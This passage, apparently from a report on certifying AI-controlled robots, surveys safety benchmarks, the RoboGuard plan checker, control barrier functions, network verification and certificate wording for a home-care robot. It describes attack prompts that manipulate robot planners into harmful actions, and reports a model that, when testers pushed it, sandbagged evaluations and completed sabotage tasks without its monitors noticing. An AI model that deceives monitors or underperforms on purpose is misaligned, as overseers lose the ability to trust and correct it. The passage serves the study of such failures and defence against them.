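The benchmark's successor, ASIMOV-2.0, comes closer to the decisions a robot has to make. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) found that three leading models identified the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. The best result for judging how an action would change the risk was 74%. In another part of the benchmark, the models received a limit such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" and had to point to objects in a picture that were within that limit. They broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

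Jindal and colleagues hope that closing such gaps will help AI systems meet standards such as ISO 13849-1. Level e of that standard allows at most one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, but a robot that made one such choice an hour and failed 38.6% of the time would break a limit every two or three hours.

Google DeepMind has since added tests closer to operation. Parada reports that ASIMOV-Agentic, released with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the next version, announced in November, as the company's most capable action model. The release included 1,500 prompts designed to induce a robot to do something dangerous. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, the system scored 98.8% when it used the general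 model Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 73.5% for ER 2. If each prompt counts once, failures fell from about 400 to 18, a big improvement, though on the company's own test.

Google DeepMind's models can detect people who enter the robot's area and stop work, but the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* calls this "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". So the tea robot would still need its separate stopping function.

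### Tests of movement

*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), an independent benchmark, scores what action models do in a simulator, because a model that answers every question about hot cups correctly can still knock one over. Its rules, written in signal temporal logic, cover violations such as pressing too hard, disturbing other objects and destabilising an object in the gripper. The benchmark also reports how serious the worst violation was.

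Fifteen of the action models completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, but 18% to 28% of their runs were unsafe. In simulated kitchens, 38% to 56% of the *successful* runs broke at least one rule. A tea robot with this record would usually deliver the tea, but a test that checked only whether the cup arrived would miss most of what the robot did wrong on the way.

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) uses limits that an engineer could reuse in a safety function, such as a maximum contact force and a minimum distance from fragile objects. It also tests models with misleading instructions and blocked camera views. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) includes 19,700 collision-free demonstrations, so developers can use it to train models as well as test them.

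These three benchmarks use simulators, but the company Robocurve evaluates robots in real conditions. It put a doll of a baby next to a baguette and told a robot to stab the object that was not the bread. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that robots exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27% of Robocurve's tests, and in 88% when the testers blurred the camera images. The second figure matters for a care home, where steam from a teapot could also blur a robot's camera images.

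### A guard that checks each plan

Since nobody can read the planner's beliefs, designers can put a separate guard between its plans and the robot. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) already used temporal logic in this way for robots with language models. Such systems usually needed people to list the constraints in advance, according to Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*. Their own guard, RoboGuard, derives the constraints from the robot's surroundings:

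1. The designers write a few general rules in English, for example that the robot must not harm anyone, and describe what the robot can do.
2. During operation, the robot maintains a map of places and objects and how they connect.
3. A second language model, which never sees the user's request, reads the rules and the map and writes constraints in temporal logic.
4. A conventional program checks the proposed plan against these constraints. It passes on a plan that satisfies them and replaces one that does not.

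If the tea robot's map showed a resident on the floor of the east corridor, the guard might write □¬goto(east_corridor). The robot then could not carry out any plan that used that corridor, however the planner produced it.

The fourth step comes with a theorem that the resulting plan always satisfies the constraints, whatever the planner proposes. This is close to a narrow reasoning property. The map serves as a list of beliefs outside the learned model, and an examiner can read it and compare it with the building.

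No theorem covers the third step, where the second language model may write the wrong constraints or miss one. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute RoboGuard's failures to such errors. In some of their scenarios, for instance, the guard had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. The guard also depends on an accurate map, as a BDI agent depends on accurate beliefs.

The team tested RoboGuard with prompts that manipulate a planner into proposing harmful actions. In simulation, the most effective of these led to unsafe behaviour 92.3% of the time without the guard and 2.3% with it. Even when the attacker could see the guard's internal state, the rate was 5.2%. The robot completed all the harmless tasks with the guard in place. On a real wheeled robot, the guard stopped all 35 harmful requests. By the formula for clean trials, this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about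 8% for requests of this kind.

RoboGuard needs a plan with named steps, such as "go to the kitchen". An action model outputs a stream of motor commands, which contains no such steps for RoboGuard to check. Even a named step such as "go to room 4" doesn't specify how fast the robot will pass a resident on the way, and Ravichandran and colleagues accept that their logic may be unsuitable where the physics of movement is critical.

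### A speed limit that depends on distance

Designers can limit the movement itself with a *control barrier function*, an established tool in robotics. They choose a quantity *h* that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. For the tea robot it could be

*h* = *d* − 0.5

where *d* is the distance in metres to the nearest person. The robot may approach, but *h* must not shrink too quickly for its current size:

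rate of change of *h* ≥ −*kh*

If *k* = 1 per second and the resident is standing still, a robot driving towards her at speed *v* shrinks *h* at the rate *v*, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ *d* − 0.5. The robot may drive at up to 1 metre per second when she is 1.5 metres away and 0.3 metres per second at 0.8 metres, and it has to stop at half a metre. Under this condition, *h* can't fall below *h*₀e⁻ᵗ, where *h*₀ is its starting value and *t* is the time in seconds. This bound never reaches zero, so a robot that starts outside the half-metre limit stays outside it.

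A small program between the learned model and the wheels can enforce the limit. If the model outputs a speed of 0.5 metres per second when the resident is 0.8 metres away, the program reduces it to 0.3. The proof doesn't depend on why the model output the higher speed.

The guarantee does depend on what people do. If the resident walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the condition becomes *v* ≤ *d* − 2.1. The robot must stop when she is 2.1 metres away, and at 1.5 metres it must reverse at 0.6 metres per second or more. If a wall blocks it from reversing, no permitted command is left and the guarantee ends. The proof also assumes accurate distance measurements and wheels that respond without delay.

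Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* similarly recommends using the action model that runs on the robot itself with two other components. A planner should interpret the situation, and separate, hardware-specific controllers should prevent collisions and limit force.

### Proofs about small networks

If the learned part is small, verifiers can sometimes prove a property of the network itself. Suppose a tiny network sets the tea robot's speed *v* from two numbers, the distance *d* to the nearest person and the speed *w* at which she is approaching:

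- *a* = max(0, *d* − 0.5)
- *b* = max(0, *w*)
- *v* = max(0, 0.5*a* − 0.3*b*)

The designers want to verify that *v* is at most 0.3 metres per second whenever *d* is between 0 and 1 metre and *w* is between 0 and 1.6 metres per second. They can do this without testing each of the infinitely many inputs. Over this range, *a* lies between 0 and 0.5, and *b* between 0 and 1.6. Therefore 0.5*a* − 0.3*b* is at most 0.25, and the property holds for every input in the range.

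Here the inputs play the part of beliefs, and the proof leaves open whether they are accurate.

Larger networks are harder to verify because these ranges become less exact with every layer. The verifier then has to distinguish cases according to which units are at zero, and 300 units can produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks of this size, each with only five inputs, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They ruled out most cases without examining them individually. Verifiers have since handled far larger networks, but many of those are image classifiers, and the usual claim is only that tiny changes to one picture don't change its label. Proofs about controllers have typically concerned networks much smaller than these classifiers.

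Proving something similar about a vision-language-action model is difficult both because of the model's size and because the condition in a property such as "if there is a person in the picture, slow down" has no exact definition. A colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 numbers, and nobody knows how to write down which combinations of them show, for example, a resident lying on the floor.

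### Written reasoning in place of beliefs

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. These steps often read like a list of beliefs and intentions, so a certifier may be tempted to check them as if they were one. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) includes "thinking about safety before acting" among its layers of protection.

Jindal and colleagues give an example that shows both the value and the limits of such text. The model had a rule against touching anything hot from friction, and had to point to the objects in a picture that it was allowed to touch. It wrote that it must avoid the smoking part of a rope, then pointed to that same part. Its text shows that it did so because it had misread the request as asking for the forbidden objects. An engineer could learn a lot from this, but a monitor that only checked whether the model had recognised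 the danger would have approved the answer.

The team then trained a model on 200 examples to list every object, mark each as allowed or forbidden, and point only to the allowed ones. Given the same picture, the model now avoided the smoking rope, and across the benchmark it broke fewer limits than any of the other models. An examiner could check each entry in its list against the picture, but the list doesn't show why the model marked one coil of rope as forbidden and another as allowed.

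Writing out the steps also helped RoboGuard, which let through 4.3% of harmful requests with them and 12.8% without them in one set of simulations. These results show that the text improves the answers, but it may not accurately record how the model reached them. Unlike a BDI agent, whose plans depend on its stored beliefs, a learned model need not act on what it has written. Examiners could change "forbidden" to "allowed" for one object in the text and check whether the answer changes. If it never does, they can learn little about the model's choice from the text.

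The evidence on whether written reasoning exposes bad behaviour comes from text models, not robots. Winsome Marketing, summarising an OpenAI study with 13 evaluations, reports that monitors did substantially better when they read a model's reasoning than when they watched only its actions. The study called leading models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so".

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* defines monitorability as how far a model's written reasoning contains incriminating information about misbehaviour. Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its reasoning, scoring 60.9% against Sol's 16.1%, according to Forkast. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in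 evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors. It saw no evidence of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. So the results don't show that Astra conceals its reasoning in ordinary use. But The Stack quotes the system card's finding of "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths", and OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

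Astra uses a *looped* design, in which data can pass through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

Robots could inherit this problem, because their planners are often adapted from general models. ER 2, for example, is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to its model card (Google DeepMind, 2026). If a certificate for the tea robot relied on written reasoning, then after every model change the certifying body would have to measure again how much that reasoning reveals.

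## Choosing the target and wording the certificate

Suppose a manufacturer wants a certificate for a robot that helps a man who lives alone. The robot fetches things he asks for and reminds him to take one tablet at 8 a.m. and another at 8 p.m. He keeps the tablets in a box with a sensor in the lid, and the robot never handles them. A small BDI agent decides when to remind him, a separate planner steers the robot around the flat, and a language model chats with him.

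The assessor can certify the robot against a catalogue of rules, certify a narrow property of the agent, or combine the two.

### Six questions for the assessor

Choosing a target starts with the harms the robot could do, because they may rule out both targets. If the worst thing it could do were to knock the man over, a function that stops the wheels would protect him better than a proof about the agent or a code of conduct. A double dose, however, can result from a decision. The robot might remind him to take a tablet he has already taken, and he might trust the robot over his own memory. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of conflict in *Who Should I Believe?* by showing 176 people videos of a healthcare robot that contradicted a person's memory. A missed dose can also harm him, so staying silent would not make the robot safe.

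The assessor then needs to know which rules can be stated precisely. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) considers replacing "driver" or "pilot" with "autonomous system" in the Highway Code or the Rules of the Air, but the result would still be ambiguous. Similarly, if a handbook tells home carers to "encourage" a client to take his medicine, a programmer still doesn't know how often the robot may repeat itself. By contrast, a rule requiring at least six hours between doses is precise.

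Rules cannot exclude some harms, such as the man tripping over the robot, but the assessor can limit how often they happen. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes Myers and Saigol's scheme for automated cars, which combines measurable rules that the car must always obey with a list of bad outcomes that must not occur too often.

A narrow claim also requires a decision-maker that the assessor can inspect separately. The reminder agent qualifies, but the assessor should ask for every route by which the robot could prompt the man to take a tablet. For example, if he has already taken his tablet and asks the language model whether it is time for it, the model might say yes. A proof about the agent would still hold even if he then took a second dose, because the agent never intended a reminder. The manufacturer has to stop the language model from answering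 such questions or make it pass them to the agent.

The fourth question is how much the operating domain varies. *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (2016) models a domestic robot that must reach a person within a time limit, avoid colliding with him and recharge before its battery runs out. It models one open-plan floor as a grid, and its results would not apply to a flat with a narrow corridor and a pet. The reminder agent receives much the same inputs in every home: the time, the prescription and the state of the box. A narrow claim can therefore cover many more homes than a catalogue claim about the same robot.

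If the manufacturer updates the software every month, a year-long series of tests will always describe an old program. The assessor needs to know this before choosing the evidence.

The last question is who will rely on the certificate. An engineer connecting the agent to a new pill box can use a formula about beliefs. The man's daughter wants to know whether she can stop phoning him every evening, and she can't learn that from any property of the agent alone.

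For this robot, the answers support combining the two targets. One serious harm comes from a decision the assessor can inspect, but the people who rely on the certificate also need to know about the box, the wheels and the language model.

### Reactions, rules and principles

In their 2020 paper on certification, Fisher and colleagues propose dividing an autonomous system's behaviour into three layers, mainly to separate normal situations, where the system follows rules, from unusual ones, where it may have to break them.

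| Layer | What it covers | In the home-care robot | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Low-level control, like an autopilot | Braking, gripping a glass | Tests, simulation, proofs about control |
| Rules | Prescribed behaviour, like the Rules of the Air | Reminding him at eight, keeping six hours between doses | Model checking, other proofs, tests, runtime monitors |
| Principles | Priorities for situations that no rule foresaw, like a pilot's airmanship | Deciding whether to call his daughter against his wishes | Model checking of explicit reasoning |

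The layers are a way of sorting decisions and need not match separate programs. Some robots hardly need the third layer. A robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck or overheats can switch itself off, but a robot that someone depends on for medicine can't always do that.

The principles layer had the least evidence. Fisher and colleagues recommend using scenarios to assess systems that have no explicit ethical reasoning to verify, but their review of testing found no proposals for testing this layer. Benchmarks such as ASIMOV have since provided scenarios, though their scores are averages.

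The paper also recommends that regulators specify which regulations the system must obey, what overall result they expect, and what would be bad. The list of bad outcomes has to include things too obvious to write down for a person, such as bringing the man a neighbour's tablets. Regulators should also specify how busy the system will be, because otherwise an air traffic control system could avoid every collision by grounding all aircraft, and the home-care robot could avoid dropping anything by refusing to fetch.

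Fisher and colleagues suggest looking for the missing requirements in the way people qualify for the same job. The assessor lists what the training tests, what it takes for granted, which laws apply and when a person may break them, and what the equipment assumes about its user. What the training takes for granted is easy to overlook. No rule tells a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft has two wings, because she would notice if one came off, but designers would have to build that check into an autonomous system. Similarly, a home carer would notice that today's tablets are a different colour without being told to check.

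Even with the division into rules and principles, the robot still has to recognise when a situation is unusual enough to justify breaking a rule. Fisher and colleagues ask how it could do this but leave the answer to later work. Suppose the man is in pain and wants the robot to fetch the box for an extra tablet. If the robot treats this as an emergency, it may help him take an overdose. If it refuses, he may stop trusting it. Fisher and colleagues warn that refusing a request over a minor illegality erodes trust very quickly.

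*ARC* (2026), a later proposal, instead divides the work into three layers. The first tests the underlying AI model, the second certifies the capabilities of the whole robot, and the third authorises it for a particular site. *ARC* contends that no existing framework provides a working procedure for distinguishing what a robot *can* do from what it is *authorised* to do, and for whom. For example, an assessor might find that the home-care robot gives reminders reliably, yet authorise it only for people with simple prescriptions and good memories. *CRAB-H* (2026), which applies the scheme to healthcare, declares a commercial interest because the company Wybe Labs develops tools for this kind of governance.

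### Three draft certificates

A catalogue certificate might state that the robot obeys 20 listed rules in any single-storey flat without pets. The rules would include bringing only what the man asks for, keeping doorways clear and calling for help if he falls.

The narrow certificate would state that the agent never decides to remind him of a dose that it believes he has taken. In the notation for agents, with *taken* and *due* referring to the current dose:

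□(B taken → ¬I remind)

An agent that never reminds him of anything would satisfy this formula, so it needs a companion:

□(B due ∧ ¬B taken → ◇(I remind ∨ I call_daughter ∨ B taken))

If a dose is due and the agent does not believe the patient has taken it, the agent must eventually intend to remind him, intend to call his daughter, or come to believe that he has taken it. The call is for cases in which the agent can't tell whether he has taken the dose. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so tests have to show that the reminders arrive on time.

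The third draft is an assurance case. Fisher and colleagues use this term for a structured argument that a system is fit for a particular use, judged by named concerns such as safety or security. For the risk of a double dose, the argument could run as follows:

1. The agent never intends to remind him of a dose that it believes he has taken. Model checking supports this.
2. When he opens the box to take a tablet, the agent comes to believe that he has taken the dose, except in at most 1 case in 1,000. Repeated openings of the box support this.
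3. Nothing else in the robot prompts him to take a tablet. A review of the software and attempts to provoke the language model support this.
4. If the box loses its radio link, a monitor stops the reminders and calls his daughter. Tests with deliberate faults support this.

He takes 730 tablets a year. If all four statements hold, the robot wrongly reminds him, on average, at most about once every 16 months. In 10,000 homes, that could still mean 7,300 wrong reminders a year. An assessor may decide that this is too many and require a second sensor, ideally with its own battery.

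The table compares the three drafts. The costs are invented and assume €20 per trial and €20,000 for the proof. Each tested failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence that all these limits hold at once.

| | Catalogue | Narrow property | Assurance case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | About 6,000 clean trials for each of 20 rules | Model checking of the agent | The proof, about 4,600 clean trials for each of five key assumptions, a software review and fault tests |
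| Assumptions | The trials resemble real homes; the software stays the same | Only the agent issues reminders; the inputs to the proof include every case | Opening the box means taking the tablet; the monitor works; the list of hazards is complete |
| Invented cost | €2.4 million | €20,000 | €600,000, of which €460,000 is for trials |
| A harm that gets through | He asks for grapefruit juice, which interacts with his tablets, and the robot brings it | The box misses an opening, and the robot reminds him again | He opens the box, the phone rings, and he forgets the tablet |

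Even after spending €2.4 million, the assessor could not truthfully write that the robot obeys the catalogue. The trials would support only an upper limit on how often it breaks each rule.

The assurance case is the best choice here because it includes the cheap proof and uses the trial budget to test the proof's assumptions. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes making such cases part of the framework of standards and regulation. It warns that current rules could keep autonomous machines out of the European market even when the machines would make work safer.

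However, an assurance case is only as good as its list of hazards. Fisher and colleagues point out that certification usually assumes a finite, fixed set of hazards that people can identify beforehand. If nobody thinks of grapefruit juice, it will be missing from both the assurance case and the catalogue.

### When the software changes

Software companies often rebuild and test a product automatically after every change. Jilk notes that they would also have to redo any proof about the whole agent each time. A separate governor, however, can stay the same even if the agent learns. The assessor only has to confirm that the governor is still the last step before the robot acts and that the new software can't tamper with it.

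The governor depends on what its inputs and outputs mean. Suppose the home-care robot's governor blocks any reminder within six hours of a recorded dose.

| Change | Proof about the whole agent | Separate governor |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses politer moments for reminders | Repeat | Keep |
| A new language model chats with him | Repeat if it is part of the agent | Keep if reminders still pass through the governor |
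| The box reports its weight instead of each opening | Repeat | Revise, because the input has a new meaning |
| A new gripper can open the box | Repeat | Revise, because the robot has a new action |
| The pharmacist requires eight hours between doses | Repeat if the agent uses the interval | Revise the rule |

The last revision may be trivial. If the original proof covers any interval, somebody only has to check that the new number is correct.

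Repeating a proof can take less work than Jilk suggests. The model checker took less than a minute for each property of the 2019 governor with two tasks, but about three days with three tasks. Fisher and colleagues add that developers can replay an old proof in a theorem prover, a program for writing and checking proofs, and in some cases need to step in only where something has changed.

An update can invalidate other evidence even if it leaves the governor unchanged. If an update delays the morning reminder until eleven, the governor will allow the late reminder because the last dose was 15 hours earlier. The assessor therefore has to repeat the timing tests and, if the update changes how the robot drives, the stopping tests.

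A robot that learns can change between updates. Suppose the man teaches it to bring him a whisky with his evening tablet. The governor for doses would not help, because it has no rule about whisky. Fisher and colleagues describe two ways to assess a new behaviour. Someone can check it while the robot is out of service, or the robot can check it during operation, which requires fast methods.

### What readers take a certificate to mean

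A manufacturer that held any of the three certificates might want to advertise a "certified ethical robot". That label would suggest that the robot weighs right and wrong in general, when the assessor had examined reminders and a few physical risks. An exact certificate might read:

Version 4.1 of the reminder program, assessed on 3 March, never decides to remind the owner of a dose that it believes he has taken. Tests indicate that the robot misses at most 1 in 1,000 openings of the pill box. When it misses one, it may remind him of a dose he has already taken. The assessment does not cover whether he swallows his tablets or what he eats and drinks with them.

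The third sentence is probably the most useful for his daughter, because it describes a mistake she can prepare for. Without it, she might overlook the words "that it believes" in the first sentence.

The version and date matter because the evidence concerns one program at one time. WIK's *Trust in data processing* similarly describes data-security seals in Germany as confirmation that a company met the criteria on a specific date. It identifies 49 seals and certificates that might be relevant to small and medium-sized firms, and notes that firms often can't judge a seal without researching it themselves.

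The word "safe" can also mislead. In their 2018 paper on self-certifying systems, Fisher and colleagues stress that certification does not guarantee safety. It establishes that the system is legally "safe enough" and that the risk of using it is acceptable.

Companies also have reasons to prefer broad language. In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) warn that AI developers may be tempted to overstate their commitment to responsible AI, and that outsiders have limited access to check. Even an honest company may describe an exact result in much broader terms. IMPO's *Safety Group Gives First Certification to Customer-Facing Robot* reports that Tally, a shop robot, was certified to UL 3300, a specific safety standard. Its maker's chief design officer said the company had designed Tally "to earn trust from shoppers". A shopper who reads that quote alongside the certification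 could easily think that UL 3300 measures trustworthiness.

No published study seems to examine how buyers or users interpret a robot's safety or ethics certificate. The closest evidence comes from labels on other AI products. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label rating their trustworthiness from low to high. People trusted products with better labels more, were more willing to use them and put a higher price on them. They rated unlabelled products about as highly as those with the middle label.

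Pfeuffer's label combined seven criteria into one score, so buyers could not tell from a product's colour how it had done on any one of them. An "ethical robot" label would have the same drawback. Pfeuffer also notes that when a certificate is optional, buyers may assume that a product without one hasn't been assessed yet. A home-care robot that failed its assessment would then look the same as one whose maker never applied.

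*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports weaker effects. Seals generally did not increase trust in an AI system unless people trusted the institution that issued them. Participants understood seals about verification least, although they wanted verification most. A seal for a proof about the reminder agent would probably have the same problem.

For *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski et al. (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. They found that labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but that worries about performance, which are the main ones the man's daughter has, were harder to address.

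An overbroad label may eventually hurt the manufacturer too. According to a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI, one study found that unreliable AI systems lost more trust when they were certified, because people had expected more of them. These studies can't show how a family would react after a double dose, but they give an assessor good reason to test the wording before issuing the certificate.

For the home-care robot, the assessor could show the draft certificate to 20 people who look after a parent and ask them, "If the robot reminds your parent to take a tablet, could they already have taken it?" If many answer no, the assessor should rewrite the certificate, even if every sentence in it is true.
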